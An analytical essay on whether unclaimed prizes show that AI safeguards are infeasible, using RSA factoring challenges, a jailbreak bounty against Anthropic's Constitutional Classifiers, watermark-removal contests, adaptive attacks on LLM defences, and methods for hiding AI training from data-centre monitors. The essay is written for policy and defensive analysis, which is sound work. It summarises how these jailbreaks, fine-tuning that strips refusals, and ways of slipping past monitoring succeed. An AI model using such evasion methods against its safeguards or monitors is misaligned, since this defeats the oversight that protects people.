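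The author acknowledged that these numbers are rough. The work took about 16 hours, and the author had no other experience with prizes and no deep knowledge of alignment research. The fractions of one fortieth and one quarter are guesses. The Millennium Prizes were probably a poor starting point, because they are among the most prestigious prizes and concern precisely stated problems that mathematicians already cared about. The author later thought that figures from existing alignment and machine learning prizes would have been better.

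The estimate also assumes that an hour of a newcomer's work is worth about as much as an hour of an experienced alignment researcher's, because a famous prize might attract brilliant people from other fields. A colleague doubted this, because established computer scientists already earn good money and would have a lot to lose by changing direction. Judging by smaller safety prizes, which Oliver Zhang described to the author, researchers seem to enter mostly when the topic is already part of mainstream research. Zhang advised waiting for a well-cited paper to define a problem before offering a very large prize for it.

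Counting human hours may already be outdated. OpenAI's agents put about 880,000 agent-hours into the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days, five times the human hours in the middle case. Agent-hours and human hours are not equivalent, but a sponsor can now buy a very large search in days. For alignment, the bottleneck would then be judging the results. Delaney suggests that sponsors who pay later may be able to use advanced AI to help evaluate entries. That could work well for a chip or software, but a sponsor using an AI system to judge alignment proposals would first need a reason to trust its judgement.

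## What can prizes for breaking a safeguard tell us?

Judges who cannot confirm that a safeguard works can still pay people to break it. If someone wins this kind of prize, that particular safeguard has failed, and if no one does, it looks more secure. With a prize for building a safeguard, a win shows that the goal is achievable, and the lack of a winner makes it look less feasible. For both kinds of prize, an unclaimed prize is weaker evidence than a win that judges have properly checked, because people may not have tried hard enough.

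### What a single break proves

In 1997 the company RSA Security began offering prizes for reading messages encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government had adopted two decades earlier. Volunteers who pooled their computers read the first message in 96 days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, read another in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine. The machine cost $250,000 and the prize was $10,000. After that, nobody could reasonably claim that DES was safe from a government or a rich company.

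But the break wasn't evidence against encryption in general. DES keys were short enough for a machine to try them all, and ciphers with longer keys solved that problem.

Logical notation shows what was missing. Let H(s, a) mean that safeguard s holds against attack a, counting only attacks within some budget. Then

- a robust safeguard is feasible if ∃s ∀a H(s, a), meaning that some safeguard holds against every such attack;
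- the winner of an attack prize shows that ∃a ¬H(s₀, a), meaning that some attack defeats the one safeguard s₀ in the contest;
- infeasibility would require ∀s ∃a ¬H(s, a), meaning that every possible safeguard falls to some attack.

Breaking ten safeguards is better evidence of infeasibility than breaking one, especially if the ten work differently, but those breaks still don't test safeguards nobody has built.

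The earlier formula for a failed search also works here. Let q be the probability that the safeguard holds, E the attackers' effort, and λ the rate at which they find a break if one exists. If the prize goes unclaimed, the new estimate is

q / [q + (1 − q)·e^(−λE)]

If the estimate starts at 0.50 and nobody breaks the safeguard, it rises only to 0.52 when λE is 0.1, but to 0.95 when λE is 3. A genuine break reduces it to zero.

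Attack prizes have their own selection effect. When capable attackers stay away, a safeguard looks safer than it is. A criminal who can defeat a safeguard may earn more by using the method than by claiming the prize, and an intelligence agency that published its method would probably no longer be able to use it.

### The RSA factoring challenge

RSA is an encryption method from 1977 that is still widely used. Each user publishes a large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the number to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes. Nobody knows how to find the primes from a large enough number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

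RSA Security's research arm published a list of such numbers in 1991 and challenged people to find their prime factors. In 2001 it added eight numbers with fixed prizes, from $10,000 for one of 576 bits (binary digits) to $200,000 for one of 2048. Entrants had claimed two of the eight prizes by November 2005 (MathWorld, 2005). The company closed the contest in 2007 with the other six, worth $605,000, unclaimed. According to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, the company explained that the industry now understood the strength of common algorithms much better.

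| Number | Bits | Prize | First public factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-576 | 576 | $10,000 | December 2003 |
| RSA-640 | 640 | $20,000 | November 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | $50,000, lapsed | December 2009 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | None listed | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | None listed | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | $75,000, lapsed | 19 September 2026 |
| RSA-1024 | 1024 | $100,000, lapsed | None |
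| RSA-2048 | 2048 | $200,000, lapsed | None |

False wins were practically impossible, because anyone can check an answer with a single division. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier considers this the point of the contest. He explains in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* that people outside the field announce supposed breakthroughs several times a year, and that the challenge forced them to prove their claims.

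The public record stood at 829 bits for six and a half years. Then Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit one. Weis published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026) and credited Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

Lu used AI coding agents to help adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors (GPUs), according to Lu's own technical account, as summarised by kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, although early news reports suggested that Lu had used no AI. Lu used no new algorithm, but cut the cost of the most expensive stage roughly tenfold. The calculation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. Weis needed ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored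 With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used GPUs that would otherwise have been idle.

### What the unbroken numbers had shown

The 25 years that RSA-896 went unfactored are much weaker evidence of security than they sound, because there was no prize for factoring it during the last 19. Even the original $75,000 prize would have been far too small to cover the cost. If Weis's GPUs cost as much per day as Lu's, the successful attack used about $925,000 of computing, 12 times the prize, even after AI agents had helped make the software more efficient.

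The six-year gap between the 829-bit and 862-bit records also owed more to a lack of effort than to the difficulty of the problem. Apparently, nobody with enough computers thought the next number worth the trouble. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 829-bit record, said he would expect it to need only about three times as much computing, and called the task "certainly feasible" in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

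The series of broken numbers was more informative than any unbroken one. The work that the best published general method needs to factor a number n grows roughly in proportion to

exp[1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)]

By this formula, the 862-bit number should take about 2.6 times as much work as the 829-bit one, close to Thomé's estimate. A 1024-bit number should take about 30 times as much as RSA-896, and a 2048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. Each new record let cryptographers check the formula, and their confidence in 2048-bit keys rests largely on extrapolating from it. The unclaimed $200,000 prize adds almost nothing to that confidence, because no sensible person would have spent years trying to win it.

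Cryptographers also advised against key sizes before anyone had broken them. The team that factored the 768-bit number in 2009 recommended phasing out 1024-bit keys within three or four years, and thought academics might well factor a 1024-bit number within a decade. Nobody has publicly done so, but Weis has said many organisations with large fleets of GPUs could now attack such keys. The formula suggests a cost of about $28 million at Lu's prices. A government might pay that to read another government's messages, and would have no reason to announce its success.

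The challenge also tested only one way of attacking RSA, factoring the key. In September 2026 Schneier described researchers who had forged 1024-bit RSA signatures without doing so. They used 1,380 core-years, about half of what the 829-bit factorisation had taken. The attack works only on signatures without the usual formatting, so it threatens few real systems. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, have since reduced the computing needed to forge signatures and to factor keys at 1024 bits, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Keys of 2048 bits remain secure.

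AI safeguards have no equivalent of key length, so a company has no formula for calculating how much harder a content filter has become to defeat after a change. A sponsor therefore has to rely much more on direct attempts to break the safeguard.

### Removing watermarks from AI images

An invisible watermark is a pattern in an image that people can't see but software can detect. Companies can use one to mark pictures as AI-generated, and some laws now require marks that are hard to remove. In 2024, the *Erasing the Invisible* contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference invited teams to remove such watermarks. Only entrants in one of the two tracks knew anything about the watermarking method. Scores depended on both how often a detector still found the watermark and how much the image had deteriorated, so nobody could win by ruining the pictures.

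The winning team reported removing 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with negligible damage to the images. This is strong evidence that the watermarks in the contest fail against skilled people trying to remove them. It doesn't show that every watermark would fail, or that these are useless. Most people who share an AI-generated picture make no effort to disguise it, and a fragile watermark can still identify those images.

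### Two tests of one company's safeguard

In two tests, Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard designed to block help with dangerous tasks such as making chemical weapons. The safeguard uses additional AI models to screen users' questions and the chatbot's answers. The hardest goal in both tests was to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguard on a whole set of forbidden questions.

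| | Invited test, 2024 | Public test, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Money | Up to $15,000 offered | $55,000 paid in total |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

The public test had eight levels and lasted about a week. Four people passed every level, two of them without anything close to a universal jailbreak.

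The first test alone could not show that the safeguard was secure. Suppose the first version was just as vulnerable as the second, and that finding a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours on average. A 3,000-hour test would then have failed to find one 44 per cent of the time. An official who initially thought the first version was equally likely to be this vulnerable or completely secure should have raised the probability that it was secure only from 0.50 to 0.69 after the null result.

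The first version may have been harder to break, but it refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic reduced those refusals before the public test. Blocking more requests can always make a safeguard more secure, so an attack prize provides evidence about feasibility only if people would be willing to use the safeguard being attacked.

The safeguard still had value after the successful attack. Thousands of hours of work by hundreds of people may be more than most criminals can manage. A company can also repair a safeguard on its own servers after someone breaks it, which is much harder once people have downloaded the model.

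### Why a building prize needs attackers

Anthropic also ran the revised safeguard against a fixed collection of automated attacks. Only 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent without it. A prize for blocking 95 per cent of those attacks would have gone to this safeguard. Yet people who could study its responses and try again found a universal jailbreak within a week.

A safeguard with a very low miss rate on a fixed test still offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of cloned voice clips in a laboratory test, and a fraudster can run clips through it before making a call. If each new clip has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, the fraudster has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that passes within 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 300. The fraudster then uses only that clip, so the detector may catch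 almost none of this fraudster's calls.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models against attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge shows why this matters for a prize for building safeguards. If the FTC had paid people to attack the finalists' entries before choosing winners, it might have discovered in 2024 that attackers can weaken the kind of protective distortion that DeFake, one of the winners, adds to recordings.

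Like the two-stage prizes described earlier, a contest with an attack stage can show which part of the problem entrants failed to solve. If several detectors do well on a fixed set of recordings but all fail once attackers can adapt, the remaining problem is robustness, and a sponsor could direct its next prize or grant at that.

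## How would a prize have to be designed for its failure to count as evidence?

Adding attackers to a contest corrects one source of error. A sponsor who wants a null result to be informative must also address the others in advance. That costs far more than an ordinary contest, because the sponsor must pay for a serious search and keep a record of it.

In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed prizes for technology that would let outsiders check how a data centre uses its chips. One such device would confirm that the data centre only runs AI models and does not train new ones. This goal will make a good worked example later because a sponsor can state it precisely, and nobody has yet shown that a device can meet it against an operator determined to cheat.

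### Deciding what counts as success

The sponsor should publish a numerical award criterion before the contest opens and give up the right to withhold the prize from an entry that meets it. Otherwise, an unawarded prize may only mean that the judges were too strict. A 2026 US Senate bill would require something similar for federal AI prizes of at least $1 million. The National Science Foundation would have to write targets, success metrics and validation protocols for each challenge, according to Senator Booker's office in *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*.

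Publishing every score also helps, because a pass/fail result doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. IFP cites the ZPrize contests, which paid out more than $4 million for speeding up zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs are a way to prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times. Scores like these would show how far the field had come even if nobody had reached a fixed target.

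A hidden test prevents entrants from winning by tuning their work to examples they have already seen. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, teams submit code and the organisers run it on unreleased data. But teams receive a score for each submission over three months, so they could learn something about the hidden data by submitting repeatedly. A sponsor who gives such feedback should keep a second set of data for the final ranking. ARC Prize, which runs contests for AI systems that solve puzzles, has appointed an independent academic panel to audit its testing.

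The attackers should be independent of both the entrants and the sponsor, and their budget should be fixed at about what the people the safeguard is meant to stop could spend. If the attackers can spend without limit, they may break every entry whether or not a useful safeguard is feasible, and then the prize's failure would not be evidence.

### Paying for a real search

A sponsor can choose the purse by working backwards from how informative it wants a failure to be. Under the stopping rule described earlier, entrants give up when their estimate of feasibility falls to c/(λW). To bring the estimate down to some target p*, the purse therefore has to be

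W = c / (λp*)

where c is again the cost of a person-month and λ the success rate per person-month. If c is $40,000, λ is 0.01 and the target is 0.10, the purse has to be $40 million. Halving the target doubles the purse.

Grants can reduce this sum and bring in capable teams that can't finance themselves. *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023), a review by Challenge Works and DeepSeer for the British government, describes stage-gated grants, which give a team a small sum first and more if it passes a checkpoint. If grants cover half of each entrant's costs, the entrant pays $20,000 a month and the necessary purse falls to $20 million. Starting from an estimate of 0.50, entrants would do about 220 person-months of work before giving up, so the grants would cost at most $4.4 million. The sponsor spends more than it would without grants if nobody wins, but much less if somebody does. The grantmaker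 may overlook outsiders, so teams without grants should still be able to win the prize.

Large firms and existing products should be eligible. The FTC's call-blocking contest could have closed without a winner even though a Canadian company was already screening calls. A sponsor that doesn't want to pay $20 million for something already on sale can test such products for a smaller award and report the results. Secret methods should be eligible too. ARC Prize expects leading entrants who are eligible for a prize to open-source their solutions, which suits its aim of spreading progress but could keep out a company that wants to protect its product.

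Sponsors rarely hear about abandoned projects, so a prize should also pay teams to document their failures. Delaney suggests rewarding partial results and promising failures if the team shares them. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* offers $450,000 for papers that advance understanding, and the code submitted with a paper need not score well. Stanford AIMS offers every submitting team authorship of its retrospective paper, which costs almost nothing.

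Publishing reports of failed attempts early would save other teams from repeating the same work. But news of failures discourages rivals, so a sponsor who mainly wants an informative null result should probably keep the reports sealed until the deadline.

### Measuring the search

Even a large prize doesn't guarantee a large search, so the sponsor has to measure how much work entrants do. It could require them to log their hours and computing power in return for grants and failure payments, and check a sample of the logs against code histories and cloud bills. The payments should depend on the quality of the report, because paying by the hour would encourage entrants to inflate their logs.

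To help judge whether entrants were capable, the sponsor can set a companion problem, a second task of similar difficulty that it knows to be solvable, perhaps because it has secretly paid a team to solve it. If entrants solve the companion problem but fail at the main task, their failure is much stronger evidence that the main task is infeasible.

Suppose a contest is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong contest has a 0.9 chance of producing a solution to any feasible problem, and a weak one has a 0.1 chance. An official initially thinks there is a 0.50 probability that the main goal is feasible.

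| Result | Estimate of feasibility |
|---|---|
| Main prize unclaimed, no companion problem | 0.33 |
| Main prize unclaimed, companion solved | 0.15 |
| Main prize unclaimed, companion unsolved | 0.45 |

The hard part is making the practice problem about as difficult as the real one. In Jane Street's hidden-trigger puzzle, the practice model was so much smaller than the others that solving it revealed little about whether the search was large enough for the harder models.

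Recording forecasts before the contest opens makes it harder to reinterpret the result afterwards. The sponsor could ask both optimists and sceptics how likely an award is if the goal is feasible, and how likely if it isn't. Someone who answers 0.60 and 0.05, and who starts with a 0.50 probability that the goal is feasible, has committed to lowering that probability to 0.30 if nobody wins. The sponsor can never check these conditional forecasts directly, but it can check how well the same people predicted the overall chance of an award and the result on the companion problem.

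### AI agents as entrants

AI agents make search effort cheaper. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem cost at least $11 in computing per agent-hour, whereas a person-month at $15,000 is about $94 an hour. An agent-hour may achieve less than a human hour, but agents can do some research well. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent, given similar time. This comparison is small, with only one project and two people, but if agents halve the cost of a given amount of work, that has the same effect on the search as doubling the purse.

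Agents' effort is also easier to measure, because companies bill for AI use by the token, a small unit of text, and an agent's transcript records what it tried. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that one investigation of a hacking incident used $400,000 worth of tokens. A contest sponsor could total such bills across all entrants, though the same spending produces a better search when the model is better.

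The main weakness is that copies of one model tend to fail together, like teams that share an approach. Suppose that, if the goal is feasible, any given model has a 0.5 chance of being able to find the solution, and each run of a model that is able to find it has a 1 per cent chance of success. If 1,000 runs of one model all fail, an estimated probability of 0.50 that the goal is feasible falls to 0.33, and a million more runs would barely lower it. If the sponsor divides the 1,000 runs equally among four unrelated models and all fail, the estimate falls to 0.08. Real models learn from much of the same data, so the true figure would lie between 0.08 and 0.33.

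A sponsor can measure this correlation by giving agents a set of problems with known solutions. If nearly every run solves the same half of the problems and no run solves the rest, additional runs provide almost no further evidence. Human teams that all use the same model may also miss the solutions that the model misses.

A sponsor could also run the agents itself, which would remove any doubt about who chose to enter. It would then be commissioning research, and would need the prize only to reach people with other ideas.

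### An example: checking that a data centre isn't training

If governments agreed to pause AI training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down, because the tools for checking what the chips are doing aren't ready. The blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that such tools would let data centres turn back on, but only for inference, which means running existing models.

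Researchers are working on several ways to tell the two activities apart. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which produces a rhythm in the data centre's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter designed to detect this rhythm. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only one evaded the meter, and over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs.

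Another approach limits how much data groups of chips can exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured about 100,000 times as much traffic between machines during training as during inference. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would have allowed inference while making the training runs impractically slow. But their cluster had only four chips, and its owner could easily have faked the software's readings.

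*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of the data centre. These would record a fingerprint of all data passing through them, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matched. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how auditors could keep costs down by rerunning only a random sample of the work.

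IFP notes that distinguishing training from inference may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything. Someone might immediately win a prize for that alone, and the result would reveal little. The terms below describe one possible harder test.

| Term | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | Miss no more than 4 of 181 day-long training runs, some of them disguised |
| False alarms | Raise no more than one in 473 days of ordinary work |
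| Cost | Slow inference by at most 2 per cent and add at most 1 per cent to the price of the cluster |
| Secrecy | Reveal no model weights or customer data to the outsiders |
| Attack stage | No outside team can repeatedly train undetected for less than four times the usual computing |
| Money | $20 million purse and up to $4.4 million in grants |
| Deadline | 18 months to build, then six months for the tests and attacks |

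The numbers of test days come from a statistical calculation. The detection test has 181 training runs and allows up to four misses. A device that misses 5 per cent of runs has just under a 5 per cent chance of passing, while a good device that misses only 1 per cent fails about 4 per cent of the time. A test of 59 runs with no misses allowed would give similar protection against weak devices, but the good device would fail it 45 per cent of the time. A test that is too short can therefore produce a null result by chance.

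The criterion also has to be practical for the organisers to check. A device that passes the false alarm test probably raises fewer than four false alarms a year, which inspectors could handle. Kimpson and colleagues used a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for their day-long observations. To confirm that a device met that rate, the organisers would need almost 3,000 days without a false alarm, or eight years on one cluster.

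With eight clusters, the two tests in the table would take about 12 weeks. IFP says a rack of advanced AI hardware can cost more than $3 million, so eight clusters of two racks each could cost $48 million, over twice the purse. IFP suggests that AI companies lend the equipment. Without loans, the contest would be expensive even if it failed.

For the attack stage, the organisers could borrow from IFP's proposed "grand challenge", in which teams would get their own small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams could then win money by cheating without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. IFP acknowledges that no such contest would match a top intelligence service. The contest would also be unlikely to reveal whether a spy could blackmail an employee or tamper with the hardware before delivery, so IFP wants experts to look for weaknesses like these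 on paper.

The definition of a successful attack could decide the result. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective hiding method needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. That would count as a break under the limit of four times the usual computing, but not under a limit of 1.5 times. A government that wants to slow training might be content if cheating required three times the computing, but one that wants to prevent it would not.

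Finding enough people could be difficult. To complete 220 person-months of work in 18 months, entrants would need about 12 people working full time. By IFP's count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification, although *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the subject in May. The contest would have to attract newcomers or a substantial share of the existing field.

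If nobody won, an official who started at 0.50 and accepted these assumptions would lower the estimate to 0.10. But the average of 100 person-months for a solution is a guess. If an average of 1,000 is equally likely and the logged work is still 220 person-months, the estimate falls only to 0.31. Both estimates are for a device that meets every requirement in the table and works on clusters of this size.

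The scores would help narrow down why the devices failed. If the devices raised too many false alarms, for example, the cause might be other work with a similar rhythm, which can also set off a power meter.

If no device won the prize, governments might still be able to verify a pause on training through inspectors or chips with verification built in. The result would also depend on how the prize defined training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, consists largely of inference, so a device might detect ordinary training but miss reinforcement learning. Separate awards for detecting each kind would keep failure at the harder task from hiding success at the easier one. Even a win would not show whether a country had other, undeclared data centres.

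### Other ways to find out

Challenge Works and DeepSeer found no rigorous experiment that directly compared the results of prizes and grant programmes for the same problem. The case for each method therefore rests mainly on the kind of information it can provide.

Commissioned research can show a sponsor where competent people got stuck. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, for example, invited applications for grants to develop hardware that helps outsiders check how AI chips are used. Researchers with no prize at stake also have less reason than contestants to hide weaknesses. Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain that their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so someone could exchange data between readings and avoid its immediate alarm. However, the sponsor learns only about the teams and approaches it chose to fund.

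A programme run by an agency such as DARPA can fund rival approaches, change direction when one fails, and show whether separate parts work together. IFP recommends that DARPA build complete verification systems, and cites Project Vela, the agency's earlier work on checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. Contests, however, might produce good components without showing that anyone could combine them in a working data centre at a reasonable cost.

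Asking experts is the fastest method, and they can explain what is blocking progress. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya identifies unanswered questions about whether an optical signal stays strong enough after it is split and whether factories could make enough taps. An unclaimed prize would not, by itself, reveal either problem.

The expert judgements published so far are fairly optimistic. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that people can verify, now or soon, how computing is divided between training and inference. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology for a proposed agreement between the United States and China would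 take one to two years.

But these opinions can change quickly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* described the feasibility of rapid verification as "still an open question", then added after further discussion that developing the necessary measures at short notice was feasible. Many experts are also building or funding the technology, which may make them too hopeful. A contest with a hidden test would check their forecasts.

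Regulators can also require developers to submit evidence. Developers know things about their own systems that no outside contestant can discover, such as how unusual workloads behave in a full-sized data centre. If they need approval to train or sell a model, they have a reason to find a safeguard that works and show it to the regulator.

They also have a reason to present weak evidence favourably. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing and publish how they use it. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat to verify a slowdown, but estimate that further auditing could limit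 the error to about 6 per cent.

Auditors would help only if they were independent in practice. California has passed a law to certify AI verifiers by 2028, but Stan reports that OpenAI supplied the credits for a $400,000 investigation into a hack by its own models. A regulator could instead charge developers a fee and use the money to pay auditors that the regulator chose.

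## Does an unclaimed prize justify stricter limits on AI capabilities?

Even a contest that paid for a serious search and kept good records would show only how likely a safeguard is to be feasible. The FTC warned that a failed contest should lead policymakers to consider stricter limits on voice cloning. That conclusion requires three more premises: no other safeguard would be adequate, the harm outweighs the benefits people would lose under a limit, and the limit is enforceable.

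For voice cloning, all three are open to doubt. Even if no detector works on phone calls, a bank can call customers back before a large transfer, and a family can agree on a password. Cloning also has legitimate uses, such as preserving the voice of someone who is losing the ability to speak. A scammer who has already downloaded cloning software can keep using it regardless of what companies are allowed to sell.

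### Four kinds of limit

Officials can restrict how people use an AI system or who may buy it. They can also forbid its developer to release the weights, or forbid anyone to train the system. The weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and anyone who has them can copy and alter the model.

| Limit | Example | Failed search that would support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
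| Use | Ban cloning a voice without consent | Nothing protects the person who answers the phone | Scammers already break the law |
| Sale | Make sellers check their customers | Sellers cannot screen or mark what they generate | Free software |
| Release | Keep the weights private | No safeguard survives on a downloaded model | Other developers' models |
| Training | Ban training above a certain size | No safeguard works even on the developer's own servers | Needs monitoring of chips in many countries |

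An unclaimed prize for a safeguard may therefore support one limit but not another. If nobody can build a safeguard that still works after a model is downloaded, that is a reason to keep the weights private, but not to shut down a hosted version, where the company can screen requests and suspend accounts. A limit on the size of training runs would be a particularly poor response to voice cloning, since voice models generally need far less computing power than large language models.

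### A rule for the decision

A simple rule brings the premises together. Let q be the chance that a safeguard arrives in time, H the harm without one, C the cost of the limit, including the benefits people lose, and e the share of the harm that the limit prevents. The limit is worth its cost if

e(1 − q)H > C

or, rearranged, if q is below 1 − C/(eH). Suppose that H is 100 and C is 40.

| Share of harm the limit prevents | Worth it if q is below |
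|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 40% or less | Never |

A safeguard is less likely to arrive in time than to be feasible. If a detector has a 0.80 chance of being feasible, and phone companies would have a 0.50 chance of adopting a feasible one in time, q is 0.40. A perfect limit would then be justified even though the detector is probably feasible.

An unclaimed prize affects this decision only if it moves q across the threshold. Suppose an official starts with a q of 0.70, which is too high to justify any limit in the table, and that judges never reward a safeguard that doesn't work. The effect of an unclaimed prize on q then depends on how often the contest would have found a winner if a safeguard were on its way.

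| Chance of a winner if a safeguard is on its way | q after a null result | Perfect limit? | Half-effective limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.61 | No | No |
| 80% | 0.32 | Yes | No |
| 95% | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |

The two lists of past prizes described earlier have success rates of one third and 80 per cent. So after a prize goes unclaimed, an official considering a perfect limit should impose it if the 80 per cent rate applies, and narrowly decide against it if the one-third rate does.

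The same numbers give the contest's value as evidence. Without a contest, the official imposes no limit and expects harm of 30. With the 80 per cent contest, there is a 44 per cent chance of a null result, after which the official imposes a perfect limit at a loss of 40, so the expected loss is 17.6. The contest therefore reduces the expected loss by 12.4, less any harm that occurs while it runs. The one-third contest has no value as evidence, because the official would refuse the limit whatever the result.

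A limit is sometimes justified before anyone offers a prize. If q starts at 0.50, a perfect limit costs 40 and prevents expected harm of 50. The official can impose it immediately and lift it if a contest later produces a safeguard. But a limit that prevents only 30 per cent of the harm can never be worth 40, so an unclaimed prize could not justify it.

Short limits are easier to justify than long ones. Suppose that over ten years the harm without safeguards or a limit would total 100 units and a limit would cost 40 units, with both building up evenly. Suppose also that safeguards would prevent 70 per cent of the harm over the whole period but only 20 per cent in the first two years. A perfect ten-year limit would then prevent the remaining 30 units of harm at a cost of 40, while a two-year limit would prevent 16 at a cost of 8. An official could adopt the shorter limit and then review the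 evidence.

The rule treats q as fixed, but people can change q. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from building AI depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. An official who thinks q is too low can therefore fund more research, with or without imposing a limit.

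### Models that anyone can download

A missing safeguard most directly supports a limit on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can protect a hosted model with filters, but a user who has downloaded a model can switch them off, so any lasting protection has to be part of the model itself.

Built-in protection has not held up well. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests or to suppress what it knows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small amount of further training can consistently undo such safeguards. Developers of stronger defences often report that these withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

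Removing dangerous material from the training data works better than adding defences afterwards, because the model never learns the material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* cites a 2025 collaboration which found that this filtering can be more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

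Filtering training data also has limits. A model trained on data without information about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a document containing the answers. One attempt to filter the training data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. Filtering may also be poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

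Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo the safeguards on any model. A prize for a safeguard that nobody could remove would therefore almost certainly go unclaimed, and the lack of a winner would add little to what researchers already believe. A better prize would reward a safeguard that takes at least a stated amount of money, data and expertise to remove. Nobody knows whether developers can make removal hard enough to stop serious attackers.

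A sponsor would also need a common test. *TamperBench* (2026) says that researchers use different attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. It offers a shared set of tests and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine attacks. Few developers publish anything similar. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to train it for harmful purposes before release.

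### Release cannot be undone

A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not the copies of a model that people have downloaded, so waiting is more valuable before releasing a downloadable model. Suppose a new model has a 0.70 chance of having a built-in safeguard that holds, releasing it without one would cause harm of 100, and never releasing it would lose benefits of 40. Releasing it now has an expected loss of 30, so it is better than never releasing it. But suppose the developer could spend a year paying outsiders to attack the safeguard, losing 5 in delayed benefits, and would then know whether it holds. The expected loss falls to 15.5, because the loss is 5 if the safeguard holds and the developer releases the model, and 40 in total if the safeguard fails and the developer withholds it.

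This calculation assumes that nobody else releases an equally dangerous model during the year. If somebody does, the delay prevents very little. OpenAI relied on similar reasoning in 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) recounts that the company trained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. The paper objects that this standard shifts, because each release makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison, and that the least careful developer sets it for everyone.

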